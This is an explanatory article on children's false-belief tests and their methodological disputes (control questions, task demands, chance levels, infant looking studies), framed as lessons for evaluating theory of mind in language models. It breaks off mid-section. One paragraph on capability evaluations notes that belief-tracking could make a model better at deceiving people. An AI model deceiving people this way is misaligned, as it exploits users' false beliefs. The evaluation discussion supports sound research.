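# What False-Belief Research in Children Teaches Evaluators of AI Social Reasoning

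## What is a false-belief test, and what is it meant to show?

A false-belief test is a short story or scene in which a character is wrong about something, followed by a question that a subject can answer correctly only by taking the character's mistaken belief into account. For example, Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves, and someone moves the toy to a cupboard. Children are then asked where Jill will look when she comes back. Older children say the drawer, but younger ones consistently say the cupboard, where the toy really is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which gives this example, children all over the world move from the wrong answer to the right one, typically in the preschool years.

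Psychologists use the test to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and to use those states to explain or predict what they do. This definition has been stable for decades, and *Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025) gives much the same one. But developmental psychologists have argued for over forty years about what the test measures. AI researchers now give the same stories to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and they face the same difficulty because they can see the answers but not the ability behind them.

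### A chimpanzee and three philosophers

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one, meaning that it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a "theory" because nobody observes mental states directly and because attributing them makes it possible to predict behaviour.

The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had spent ten years in laboratory testing. She watched four half-minute videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to reach bananas that were overhead, outside the cage wall, behind a box, or behind a box loaded with cement blocks. The trainer paused each tape at the end, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room so he could not give away the answer. She chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the cement-block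 problem.

Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah saw what the actor wanted and assumed he knew how to get it. They could rule out that she was simply matching objects in the tape to objects in the photograph, since every scene contained every object. But she might have recognised a familiar sequence and chosen the picture that completed it, or chosen what she would have done in the cage. They accepted that this first experiment could not decide among the remaining explanations.

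The philosophers Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman replied in the same journal, and their replies led to the false-belief test. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, restate the central argument, which they credit to Dennett and others. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket, B is looking for food, and A predicts that B will look in the basket. A may have worked out what B believes, but A may equally have noticed only that the chocolate is there. If B's belief is true, predicting from the belief and predicting from the facts give the same answer, so no number of correct answers can show which A is doing. The two methods give different answers only when the belief is false.

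Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, reached a similar design from a different argument. He asked why Sarah could not have predicted the actor's behaviour from facts about behaviour alone. He thought the best reply would be that this would require an extremely complex inference, while an inference using the actor's beliefs would be fairly simple. To create cases where that holds, he proposed changing the scene without the actor's knowledge: "Let her see that the key is turned while he is not looking". Harman's proposal, as *Three decades of False Belief Task* (Balmaceda, 2016) recounts it, is almost the finished test. One chimpanzee watches another see a banana go into an opaque container. While the second is distracted, somebody moves the banana to a similar container nearby. If the first chimpanzee expects the second to search the original container, it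 has a concept of belief.

Bennett added that actions show what somebody thinks only if we assume something about what they want. To predict where Jill will look, we have to assume she wants the toy. The standard stories make that desire obvious so that only her belief is in question.

Thirty years after Premack and Woodruff's paper, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed recent research and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perception and knowledge of others, but none that they understand false beliefs. Kano et al. (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, later recorded apes looking in anticipation at the place where a mistaken actor would search. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still describes false-belief understanding in apes as doubtful. Researchers have used the false-belief test mainly with children.

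### The three standard tests

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner ran the first false-belief test in 1983, with cardboard figures and boxes on a small stage. Maxi puts some chocolate in cupboard x and goes away. While he is out, his mother moves it to cupboard y. When Maxi returns, the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate, and the correct answer is cupboard x.

Children saw two stories of this kind and had to point to the right place in both. None of the 3–4-year-olds did so, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds, according to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry. A child who pointed at random would get both right a quarter of the time. Wimmer and Perner also checked whether the children had forgotten the story, and found that this explained only a minority of the 4–6-year-olds' errors. They had forgotten the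 chocolate's first location in about 20% of the cases where they answered wrongly.

In the next part of the story, Maxi's brother wants the chocolate too, and Maxi decides to mislead him. Since Maxi thinks the chocolate is in x, he will send his brother to y, not knowing that it is actually there. In another version, Maxi wants to tell his grandfather the truth, so he names x. Children who had answered the first question correctly also answered these later questions correctly 85% of the time, regardless of age, which is decent evidence that they had not just guessed the first answer.

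Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) shortened the story to test the idea that autistic children have a specific difficulty with other people's beliefs. Their version, the Sally-Anne test, became the standard one. Sally, a doll, puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne, another doll, moves it to her box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks three questions:

- The belief question: "Where will Sally look for her marble?" (The basket.)
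- The reality question: "Where is the marble really?" (The box.)
- The memory question: "Where was the marble in the beginning?" (The basket.)

Only the belief question tests theory of mind. The other two are control questions, which show whether the child noticed the move and remembers where the marble started. An experimenter can attribute a wrong answer to the belief question to trouble understanding beliefs only if the child answers both control questions correctly. A right answer from a child who fails the controls is also weak evidence of theory of mind, since that child may not have noticed that the marble moved.

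Twenty-three of the 27 typically developing children, most of them about four, passed, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of the 20 autistic children passed, although they had a higher mental age than the other groups and every child answered the control questions correctly. Baron-Cohen and his co-authors concluded that the autistic children had a specific difficulty attributing beliefs, and that general intellectual disability did not explain it.

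The control questions test the parts of the task one at a time, but the whole task may still be harder than its parts. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a way to check this, using a task that is just as difficult but doesn't involve anyone's thoughts. Debbie Zaitchik supplied one in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child says where the ball will be in the picture. Bloom and German report that older autistic children pass this false-photograph task but fail the false-belief test, which supports the 1985 conclusion.

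The misleading-container test has no moving object. Wimmer and Perner, with Juergen Hogrefe, tried a version with a matchbox in 1986, on 72 children aged three to ten. By Balmaceda's account, children under four failed and nearly all five-year-olds passed. A year later Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer replaced the matchbox with a tube of Smarties, a sweet that British children know well. The steps are these:

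1. The experimenter shows the child the closed tube and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties.
2. The experimenter opens the tube, and it turns out to hold pencils.
3. The experimenter asks what is in the tube, as a reality check. The child says pencils.
4. The experimenter asks what a friend who has not looked inside will say. The correct answer is Smarties, and children under four tended to say pencils.

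The experimenter also asks the child what they thought was in the container before it was opened. Younger children typically don't acknowledge that they were wrong, even though they said "Smarties" aloud a moment earlier. It is debatable whether this shows a weak grasp of belief or trouble with recall. Barreau and Morton (1999), in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, analyse it in terms of how children retrieve a record of their own past belief.

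Some experimenters ask where Sally will look, and others ask where she thinks the marble is. The overall pattern is consistent despite these differences in wording. Schuwerk and Rakoczy (2021), in *Social Interaction in Infancy*, summarise a meta-analysis of 178 studies that places the change between two and a half and five years of age.

Many studies add a true-belief control, a matched version of the story in which the character's belief is correct. Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is now the box. The two versions together expose simple habits that either one alone would miss:

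| How the subject answers | False-belief story | True-belief control |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Sally's belief | Basket (right) | Box (right) |
| Names the marble's present place | Box (wrong) | Box (right) |
| Names the marble's first place | Basket (right) | Basket (wrong) |

### From an answer to an ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what a subject does on a particular test. A false-belief test measures performance, and researchers infer from it whether the child understands false belief. That inference can be wrong because a child may pass without understanding false belief, or fail despite understanding it.

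A subject may pass a false-belief test without understanding belief. The simplest way is to guess, since the Sally-Anne test offers only two places to choose from. How much a pass should raise confidence that a subject understands belief depends on a ratio, which is the chance that a subject with that understanding passes divided by the chance that a subject without it passes. If children who understand belief pass 90% of the time and guessers pass half the time, one correct answer gives a ratio of 1.8, and correct answers to five independent stories give about 19. But a subject who habitually names the first location always passes, so the ratio for one story is 0.9, and more stories of the same kind will never push it above 1. Ruling out that habit requires a differently built test, such as the true-belief control.

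A subject may also fail the test despite having the ability. Bloom and German point out that, besides thinking about belief, a child has to follow two characters through a story, work out that Sally could not have seen the move, remember both locations, and understand that the experimenter is asking where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. Psychologists call difficulties that are unrelated to the ability being tested task demands. Bennett raised a related worry about Sarah, arguing that her choice of photograph meant little unless one knew what she thought her task was.

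Bloom and German conclude that passing a false-belief test reveals much about a child's or an animal's concepts, but failing it may not. This is reasonable for a two-year-old or a chimpanzee, but it assumes that a subject without the ability being tested would have no other good way to pass. That assumption has to be justified separately for each new kind of subject.

Both errors bear on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) describe false-belief tasks as the litmus tests for theory of mind, but Bloom and German consider the task ingenious but very difficult, and write that it "taps one aspect of people's understanding of the minds of others". A two-year-old who fails it can still pretend, follow a gaze and help someone who has dropped something.

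One way to check construct validity is to look for convergent validity, which is agreement between tests that should measure the same ability. The explicit tests for preschoolers show this agreement. Schuwerk and Rakoczy report that children come to solve false-belief tasks, tasks that contrast how a thing looks with what it is, and tasks about how a scene looks from another side at around the same age, and that scores on these tasks correlate. Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Actions do not speak louder than words*, applied the same check to a task designed for infants. They gave it to older children and adults alongside established false-belief tests and found that it might not be a sensitive measure of false-belief understanding in children.

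### Putting the story to a language model

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it selects a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

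To test a model, the evaluator gives it the Sally-Anne story as text, ending with a question or an unfinished sentence, such as "Sally will look for her marble in the". The evaluator can then compare the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or let it write a reply and mark that. In the first method, a model that gives "basket" 0.7 and "box" 0.2 favours the right answer. Control questions and true-belief versions can also be given as text. Many recent models also work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the same model may score differently with and without this written reasoning.

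A false-belief test given to an AI system is one kind of capability evaluation, a measurement of what the system can do. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers use these evaluations to help decide what a model is fit for, whether to release it, and what safeguards it needs. Social reasoning is relevant to all three decisions. A model that can keep track of what a person wrongly believes could be a better tutor, but also better at deceiving people. If evaluators credit a model with an ability it lacks, people may rely on it too much, and if they miss an ability it has, the model may go without a safeguard it needs.

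### Four disputes

Psychologists have had four disputes about this inference. The dispute over task demands is about whether three-year-olds fail because they do not understand false belief or because the tests require more memory, language and self-control than they have. The dispute over explicit and implicit tests is about whether spontaneous behaviour, such as where an infant looks, can reveal an understanding of belief that does not show up in answers to direct questions. In the dispute over rich and lean interpretations, one side argues that children who pass are representing beliefs, and the other explains their success by something simpler, such as a rule that people search where they last saw an object. The dispute over replication began when other laboratories repeated the best-known infant studies and often failed to find the original results.

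## Do young children fail because they lack the concept or because the test is too hard?

When an experimenter asks where Sally will look, most three-year-olds choose the box, so they score well below the 50% that guessing would give. In *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, Westra (2016) describes how empiricists and nativists disagree about why. Empiricists think that children acquire the concept of belief around their fourth year, while nativists blame the failures on children's immature attention and self-control.

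### A missing concept or a hidden one

Josef Perner and the American psychologist Henry Wellman both think that the concept itself changes. Perner argues that young children do not understand representation, which is how a photograph or a belief depicts the world, sometimes wrongly. Wellman argues that children first explain what people do by their desires, emotions and perceptions, and only later by their beliefs as well. A child who thinks this way would reason that Sally wants her marble and the marble is in the box, so she will go to the box, which is the mistake three-year-olds make.

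Neither of them claims that young children know nothing about minds. Bloom and German describe a 1996 experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf. When the children later asked a parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been absent when it was put there. They were apparently sensitive to what the parent knew, but a child could do this without understanding that a parent can believe something false.

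Alan Leslie, who helped to design the Sally-Anne test, thinks that young children can reason about beliefs but the test hides this ability. He proposes that a specialised mechanism lets even very young children think about beliefs, while a separate "Selection Processor" limits how well they can use it in a particular task. Scholl and Leslie (1999) make the broader case in *Modularity, Development and 'Theory of Mind'* that theory of mind is a product of such a mechanism, or module, and not a theory that children build up. Leslie also points out that beliefs are supposed to be true. Bloom and German argue that this makes every false-belief test inherently difficult, because a child has to override the useful rule that people act in ways that get them what they want.

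They support this with tasks that are hard for three-year-olds even though nobody in them has a false belief. One is the false-photograph task, which is less of a problem for Perner because a photograph is also a representation. The "screens task" is harder for him to explain. An experimenter puts a marble in a box, hides the box and a basket behind a screen, and sets out copies of both in front. The experimenter then puts a second marble in the copy of the box and moves it to the copy of the basket. Three-year-olds fail when asked where the marble behind the screen is, although they only have to ignore what is in front of them.

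Older autistic children pass both the screens task and the photograph task, so their difficulty seems to be with beliefs. We can't infer the same about three-year-olds, because they fail both of these tasks as well as the false-belief test. But their failures don't show that they understand false belief either, since they could lack the concept and also find the tasks hard.

### What a higher score can show

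The obvious next step is to make the test easier and see whether young children do better. Unfortunately, both sides can expect them to. Suppose that *c* is the chance that a child has the ability, *s* is the chance that a child who has it copes with the demands of the test, and *g* is the chance of a correct answer otherwise. The chance of a correct answer is then:

P = cs + (1 − cs)g

The first part covers children who have the ability and manage to use it. The second covers everyone else, who may still happen to give the right answer. In the standard story, these children know where the marble is, which pulls them towards the wrong answer, so a realistic value of *g* might be 0.05. It would be 0.5 only if they were guessing between the two places.

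Now suppose that Anne takes the marble away, leaving both containers empty. The child can no longer name the marble's real location, so a child who knows nothing about beliefs may choose at random, and *g* rises to 0.5. Even if no child has the ability, so that *c* is 0, the score rises from 5% to 50%.

| Children tested | Marble in the box (g = 0.05) | Marble taken away (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
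| None have the ability | 5% | 50% |
| All have it, but none can cope with either version | 5% | 50% |
| All have it, and half can cope once the marble is gone | 5% | 75% |

The first two rows are identical, so a rise to 50% doesn't show whether the children have the ability. If *g* is no higher than 0.5, a score reliably above 50% means that some children have the ability and use it. Much of the later argument is about whether *g* is that low.

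### The evidence from 178 studies

*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies to see which changes to the test affected children's performance. The studies contained 591 conditions, each a group of children who took one version of the test. The main analysis used 362 conditions in which children judged somebody else's belief and nearly all of them passed the control questions.

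At two and a half, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. They reached 50% correct at about 44 months and were reliably above that from age four. Each year of age almost tripled the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

Many details of the test made no measurable difference. Children did equally well with puppets and real people, with moved objects and misleading containers, and with questions about where a character would look or what the character would think or say. They were also no better at reporting their own earlier false beliefs than at judging other people's. The age pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of the Sally-Anne story.

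Four changes to the test did raise scores. A group that would otherwise score 50% would score about 66% if somebody moved the object to trick the character, if the child moved the object, or if the experimenter stated or pictured the character's belief. The group would score about 68% if the object was no longer there.

The changes that made the test easier helped younger and older children about equally. Wellman and colleagues consider this a problem for the processing account, which holds that three-year-olds have the same concept as five-year-olds and fail only because the test is too hard. If that were true, an easier test should help three-year-olds most and narrow the gap between the ages, because five-year-olds can already manage the harder one.

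The youngest children did no better than chance on the easier versions either. Wellman and colleagues' statistical model predicted that even if an experimenter combined a trick, a stated belief and a missing object, children would do reliably better than chance only from about 40 months. No study had combined all four helpful changes, but in 1995 Jacqueline Woolley combined three of them in a test of children aged about 39 months, who answered 14 of 38 questions correctly.

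In 1993 Sheffield, Sosa and Hudson reported an unusually high success rate, with children of 30 and 36 months right more than 85% of the time. Cookie Monster announces, "I think my cookie is in the red box", and the experimenter immediately asks where he thinks his cookie is. A child can pass by repeating what Cookie Monster said, which puts *g* well above 0.5, so failure on this kind of question is more informative than success. In a similar study by John Flavell and his co-workers, a character called Ellie said that she thought a blue cup was white, and three-year-olds still said that she thought it was blue.

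Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, call the meta-analysis useful for method but think it brings no theoretical progress on the mechanisms behind theory of mind. In their reply, *Theory of mind and conceptual change*, Wellman and Cross (2001) accept that the findings do not definitively rule out early competence, but they think existing versions of the idea have become increasingly unlikely.

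Equal improvement in younger and older children cannot rule out the explanation that the test is too hard. Suppose that every child has the concept and that those who cannot cope with the test always answer wrongly, so that the score in the formula is simply *s*, the share who can cope. If 20% of the younger children and 60% of the older ones can cope, a change that doubles the odds of coping in both groups would raise their scores to 33% and 75%. Both groups would then have improved equally in odds, which is how Wellman and colleagues measured improvement.

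The youngest children's failure to score above 50% is harder for the processing account to explain. When the object is gone and the other children are guessing, even a few who understand false belief and can handle the test should raise the average above chance. A defender of the account therefore has to say that almost none of the youngest children can handle even this easier test. That is possible, but supporting it requires a version of the test that they can handle.

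### Self-control and language

If the test is too hard, the most popular explanation is that it requires inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a response that comes easily. Psychologists measure this ability with games such as saying "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. Children who are good at these games also tend to pass false-belief tests. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, pooled 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six. They found a moderate association between false-belief understanding and executive function, the broader set of skills that includes inhibitory control, and the association was similar across cultures.

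Children may need self-control to *express* an understanding they already have, because they must resist the urge to point at the marble. Or they may need it to *acquire* that understanding, because a child who cannot look past the real state of the world will rarely think about what somebody else believes.

Perner, Lang and Kloo's *Theory of Mind and Self-Control* tried to separate these two explanations by testing 56 children aged three to six. It used both the usual prediction question and a version in which the child has to explain a mistaken action. Explaining should remove the temptation to name the object's real location, so if self-control matters only for resisting that temptation, executive function should correlate less with explanation than with prediction. Instead, performance on a card-sorting test of executive function correlated at 0.65 with both versions. This is good evidence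 that inhibition is not the whole problem, provided that explaining a mistake really does remove the temptation.

Language raises a similar question. In *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, de Villiers and de Villiers (2025) followed 258 children aged three to five over several months. They were especially interested in sentences such as "Miriam said that she baked the bread", which can be true even if Miriam did not bake the bread. Three-year-olds have trouble with these. For example, a story might say that a woman said she found her slipper, when it was really a mouse. When asked what she *said* she found, three-year-olds consistently answer "mouse".

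At the start of the study, inhibitory control, vocabulary and comprehension of these sentences all contributed to false-belief scores. By the last round of testing, sentence comprehension was the main direct contributor, and the other two helped indirectly. On the processing account, weak language makes the test harder to understand. De Villiers and de Villiers think language plays a larger role, because these sentences give children a way to represent a false belief in the first place. They cite a training study in Mandarin in which children who practised these sentences with verbs of communication got better at false-belief tasks. In Cantonese, however, children did not seem to need to understand such sentences in order to pass.

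### Can two-year-olds pass an easier test?

To support the processing account, researchers needed a test that children well under 40 months could pass at better than chance. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) tried to build one in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*. They suspected that taking the object away had not made the task easy enough, because children still had to interpret the question, hold it in mind and produce an answer while keeping track of the character's belief. Children might be able to manage each step alone but not all of them together.

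Each child sat on a parent's lap and heard a story from a picture book. In the story, Emma finds an apple in one of two containers, moves it to the other and goes outside to play. Her brother Ethan finds the apple and takes it away, but children don't learn where. Emma then comes back to look for it. The child saw pictures of the two containers and the experimenter asked, "Where will Emma look for her apple?"

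To make answering easier, the experimenter asked two practice questions during the story. The child saw an apple beside a banana and had to point when asked, "Where is Emma's apple?" Later the experimenter asked a similar question about Emma's ball, with pictures of a ball and a frisbee. Neither question was about what Emma believed.

Setoh and colleagues then removed parts of this help to see which of them mattered:

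| Version of the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Apple gone, two practice questions with two pictures each | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Apple gone, two practice questions with one picture each | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Apple gone, one practice question | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Apple gone, no practice questions | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Apple moved to the other container, two practice questions with two pictures each | 7 of 32 (22%) |

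Guessing would produce a score of 25 or more out of 32 about once in a thousand tries. The scores of 59% and 56% are compatible with guessing, and 22% is reliably worse than guessing. Older children also did better in the version with one picture for each practice question, where 13 of the 16 older children (average age about 33 months) chose correctly, compared with 6 of the 16 younger ones (about 30 months).

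If the children who did not understand or could not cope were guessing, a score of 78% implies that *cs* is about 0.56, so more than half the children would have had the ability and managed to use it. This estimate is rough because the sample was small. Setoh and colleagues also excluded 24 children across the experiments who did not point on a practice or test question, so the result applies to toddlers willing to answer.

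Other researchers objected that *g* might not be 0.5. Rubio-Fernández, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2017), in *Can processing demands explain toddlers' performance in false-belief tasks?*, suggested that practice with "where" questions could teach children to point to the object's last location. Once Ethan has taken the apple away, its last location is the container where Emma left it, so a child with this habit answers correctly without thinking about Emma. The habit also predicts the 22% in the bottom row, because there the apple was last in the wrong container.

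*Continuity in false belief understanding from 33 to 52 months of age* (Sodian, Kaltefleiter and colleagues, 2024) reviews this exchange and a related proposal by Fenici and Garofoli, who think that children may simply associate Emma, the apple and the container where she put it. Setoh and her co-authors replied that such an association should not depend on hearing two practice questions instead of one and that, if anything, children should rely on it more when the task is harder. This reply is reasonable but works less well against Rubio-Fernández and colleagues, who argue that the practice questions create the habit.

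A new story did not settle the question. In *2.5-year-olds succeed in identity and location elicited-response false-belief tasks*, Scott, Roby and Setoh tested 96 children, half of them with a story about a ball that can turn into a toy bunny. Ava leaves the ball in a container, and Lily finds it, discovers the trick and walks off with the bunny. Ava sees her go but does not know that the bunny is her ball. Children succeeded with both this story and the apple story if their practice questions used the same question word as the test. But a child who points to the last container that held the ball would also be right. In a better check, Ethan would move the apple to the other container before taking it away, so that its last location differs from where Emma left it. The extra step would make the story harder to follow, so a failure might again be difficult to interpret.

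The basic result holds up in another laboratory and another language. Sodian and colleagues gave a German version to 75 children at 33 months, and 72% passed. But passing did not mean that children would also do well on another false-belief measure for young children. In an earlier report on 58 children from the same project, 74% passed the low-demand test, while only 5% showed full competence on the other measure and 15% showed partial competence.

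Sodian and colleagues tested the 75 children again at 52 months. Those who had passed the low-demand test at 33 months were more likely to pass a misleading-container test, even after controlling for language and executive function, as one would expect if the early test had measured something real about belief. But the correlation was a modest 0.28, and the early test did not significantly predict success on a second later test, about an object's location, even though that test was much closer to it in form. Sodian and colleagues think the location test demanded more self-control and was unusual in telling children what the character believed without showing how the character came to believe it. They may be right, but they had expected the early test to predict success on both.

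### What does the child think the question means?

A three-year-old may also fail because they misread what the experimenter is asking. Psychologists call this the pragmatic account, after pragmatics, the study of how people work out what a speaker means. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" could mean where she will look first, where she should look, or where she will end up looking after finding the basket empty. A child who wants to help Sally might think they are being asked where the marble is. Westra combines this idea with the nativist view, arguing that children's experience of talking about beliefs affects how they interpret the test.

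The easiest way to test the pragmatic account is to change the question. Siegal and Beattie did this in 1991 by asking where Sally will look *first*. According to Scott and colleagues, children of about three and a half then answer correctly more often than chance. But when Wellman and colleagues compared studies with and without such wording, they found that it helped only the older children. Both findings can be right, because three and a half is close to the age at which the average child answers correctly half the time, so a small improvement could take that group above chance without helping younger children. The longer wording may also have been harder for the youngest to understand.

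Another version of the account is that children fail because they are asked repeated questions. Adults don't usually ask again after getting a good answer, so a child who hears several similar questions may decide that the first answer was wrong and change it. If this were common, children's answers should often change from one story to the next. Wellman and colleagues were able to check this in 52 reports, and children gave the same answer to a second story 84% of the time.

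Researchers can also test children without asking them a question. Wellman and colleagues mention a completely nonverbal task by Call and Tomasello, on which children improved at ages similar to those for verbal tasks. This suggests that misunderstanding the words is not the main reason younger children do worse, although children can also misunderstand what a nonverbal game requires.

In Scott and colleagues' experiment, toddlers performed at chance when the two practice questions used "which" and the test question used "where", or the reverse. If they had only needed to get used to an adult asking them questions, any two practice questions should have helped. Their difficulty seems to have more to do with processing a particular kind of question than with understanding the situation.

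Children who misread the test should also have trouble with stories in which nobody has a false belief. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) examine this possibility in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* using true-belief controls, which older children sometimes fail.

### What changed in the method, and what stayed open

The dispute gave researchers good reason to compare scores with chance as well as with each other. A rise from 20% to 50% is the same size as a rise from 50% to 80%, but only the second is evidence of understanding, and only if a subject without the ability could do no better than guess. Wellman and colleagues add that an easier version of a test may be more sensitive, or may merely be easy to pass for the wrong reason. To find out which, researchers need to ask how a subject without the ability would answer that exact version, as critics did with Emma's apple.

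Researchers also learned that they can swap a puppet for a person, or "look" for "think", without much effect on the result, but that they should expect higher scores if they add a trick or remove the object. A study that compares two groups of children needs to keep these last two features the same for both.

Researchers still do not know when children first understand false belief. The success of two-and-a-half-year-olds makes it harder to argue that children under four do not understand it. But a defender of conceptual change can argue that the change happens earlier, or that the toddlers passed without understanding false belief. The formula cannot settle this, because a low score gives only the product of *c* and *s*, and many combinations of the two give the same product. Schuwerk and Rakoczy wrote in 2021 that it was unclear when a full understanding of belief emerges. By then much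 of the argument had moved to infants, whose looking behaviour seemed to show an understanding of belief long before they could answer a question about it.

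## Do infants show an understanding of belief that they cannot put into words?

In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner told young children a story about a mouse who leaves his cheese in one place and whose cheese is moved while he is away. The experimenter wondered aloud where the mouse was going to look, watched the child's eyes, and only then asked the child where he would look. From the age of about two years and eleven months, children looked at the place where the mouse had left his cheese, but many of them answered that he would look where the cheese really was.

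When the mouse had seen the cheese being moved, the children looked at the new location, so they were not just looking at the cheese's first location. Younger children did not look in the right place either. Scott and colleagues (2012) describe a similar experiment by Garnham with children aged 29 to 54 months, in which 88% of those aged 35 months and older looked at the original location.

Asking children a question tests their understanding of belief explicitly, while tracking where they look tests it implicitly. Between 2005 and 2010, researchers built implicit tests that required no question, and infants as young as seven months seemed to pass them.

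### Looking longer at a surprise

The violation-of-expectation method relies on infants looking longer at events they do not expect. Researchers show a scene with one of two endings and time how long each infant looks. If infants look reliably longer at one ending, researchers conclude that the infants expected the other.

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, used this method with 56 infants. Each infant watched an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box, next to a yellow one, and then reach into the green box twice more. After that, the infant saw one of four scenes:

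| What happens next | Where the toy is | Where the actor should think it is |
|---|---|---|
| The actor watches the yellow box move and return, while the toy stays put | Green | Green |
| The actor watches the toy move to the yellow box | Yellow | Yellow |
| The toy moves to the yellow box, but the actor does not see it | Yellow | Green |
| The actor watches the toy move to the yellow box but misses its return | Green | Yellow |

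Finally, the actor reached into one of the boxes and paused. After all four scenes, infants looked longer if she reached into the box where she should not have thought the toy was. If infants had expected her to reach into the box that really held the toy, this pattern would have reversed in the bottom two rows. If they had expected her to keep reaching into the green box, it would have reversed in the second and fourth rows.

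Only seven infants saw each combination of scene and ending, so each comparison in the table is based on 14 infants. Because each infant saw just one ending, a pass is a difference between groups, and we can't tell whether a particular infant passed.

The researchers observed how long infants looked. They had to assume that infants looked longer because they had expected something else, and that this expectation came from the actor's belief. Onishi and Baillargeon considered whether infants might simply expect people to search where they last saw an object. They preferred the explanation based on belief, partly because infants in other experiments they ran predicted where an actor would search even when she had to infer the toy's location from clues.

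*The Social Sense* (Kovács, Téglás and Endress, 2010) used films in which no one searches for the hidden object. A cartoon character watches a ball roll behind a screen and then leaves. The ball may come or go while he is away, and at the end the screen drops. Adults, 24 in each experiment, had to press a button as soon as they saw the ball. They were faster when they expected the ball themselves, and also when only the character had reason to expect it, than when neither did. Seven-month-olds looked longer at an empty space if the character should have thought the ball was there, even though the infants had seen it leave.

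This result is surprising because nobody had to think about the character to follow the ball. But the infants were surprised by the ball, not by anything the character did. Infants may represent what the character believes, or his presence may only have changed their own expectations.

### Looking ahead

Longer looking also may not distinguish infants who understand that someone has a false belief from those who think she is merely ignorant. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, point out that young children tend to expect an ignorant person to get things wrong. An infant who thought only that Onishi and Baillargeon's actor did not know where the toy was might therefore be surprised when she reached into the correct box, and look longer at the same ending as an infant who understood that she believed the toy was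 in the other box.

Southgate and colleagues instead measured anticipatory looking, which is where a child looks before somebody acts. They also removed the object so that both places were wrong and a child who expected a mistake would have no reason to prefer either.

The 20 children were about 25 months old. On a screen, an actor sat behind a panel with two windows and a box in front of each. A puppet bear hid a ball in one of the boxes, both windows lit up with a chime, and the actor reached through the window next to the ball. After the children had seen this twice, a phone rang and the actor turned away. The bear removed the ball and left, the actor turned back, and the windows lit up again. Children passed if they looked first at the window next to the box where the actor would think the ball was.

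There were two versions. In one, the actor saw the bear move the ball from the left box to the right and missed only its removal, so she should have expected the ball on the right. Nine of ten children looked there first. In the other, she missed both the move and the removal, so she should have expected the ball on the left, and eight of ten children looked there first. Both versions matter because a child who always looked at the ball's last location would pass the first but fail the second.

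Guessing would produce 17 or more correct looks out of 20 about once in 800 tries. But Southgate and colleagues excluded 16 other children, 11 of them because they had not looked at the correct window in the second demonstration. That rule was sensible, since a child who does not look ahead cannot reveal a prediction, but it means the result comes from a selected group. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju, & Csibra (2007)* later found no evidence of the effect.

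Treating a look as a prediction is an assumption. Children may also look at a place because something interesting happened there, and an eye tracker records both kinds of look the same way.

### Helping

Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, used a task that required infants to do more than look. A man puts a toy caterpillar in one of two boxes. A woman then moves it to the other box, either while he is out of the room or while he watches, and locks both boxes. He goes to the box where he put the toy, tries to open it, and fails.

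How a child should help depends on what the man believes. If he did not see the caterpillar being moved, he presumably wants it, so the child should get it from the other box. If he saw the move, he must want the empty box for some other reason, so the child should open it for him. The researchers recorded which box the child went to first.

| Age | Went to the toy's box when the man missed the move | Went to the toy's box when he saw it |
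|---|---|---|
| Two and a half years | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 11 of 25 |

At every age, children went to the toy's box more often when the man had missed the move. But when he had seen the move, the 16-month-olds' choices were compatible with guessing, so Buttelmann and colleagues drew a firm conclusion only for the older children. The table leaves out the many infants who did not help at all, including 18 of the 18-month-olds and 26 of the 16-month-olds.

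This test assumes that children choose a box by working out what the man wants, but the two conditions differed in more than his belief. When he was out of the room, the woman moved the toy sneakily, giggling and inviting the child to play a trick on him. She did none of this when he was watching. The game might have made the toy more interesting or given the child a reason to reveal it.

### Why would infants pass a test that three-year-olds fail?

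If these results are right, 15-month-olds succeed at something that most three-year-olds seem unable to do. Psychologists have three main explanations.

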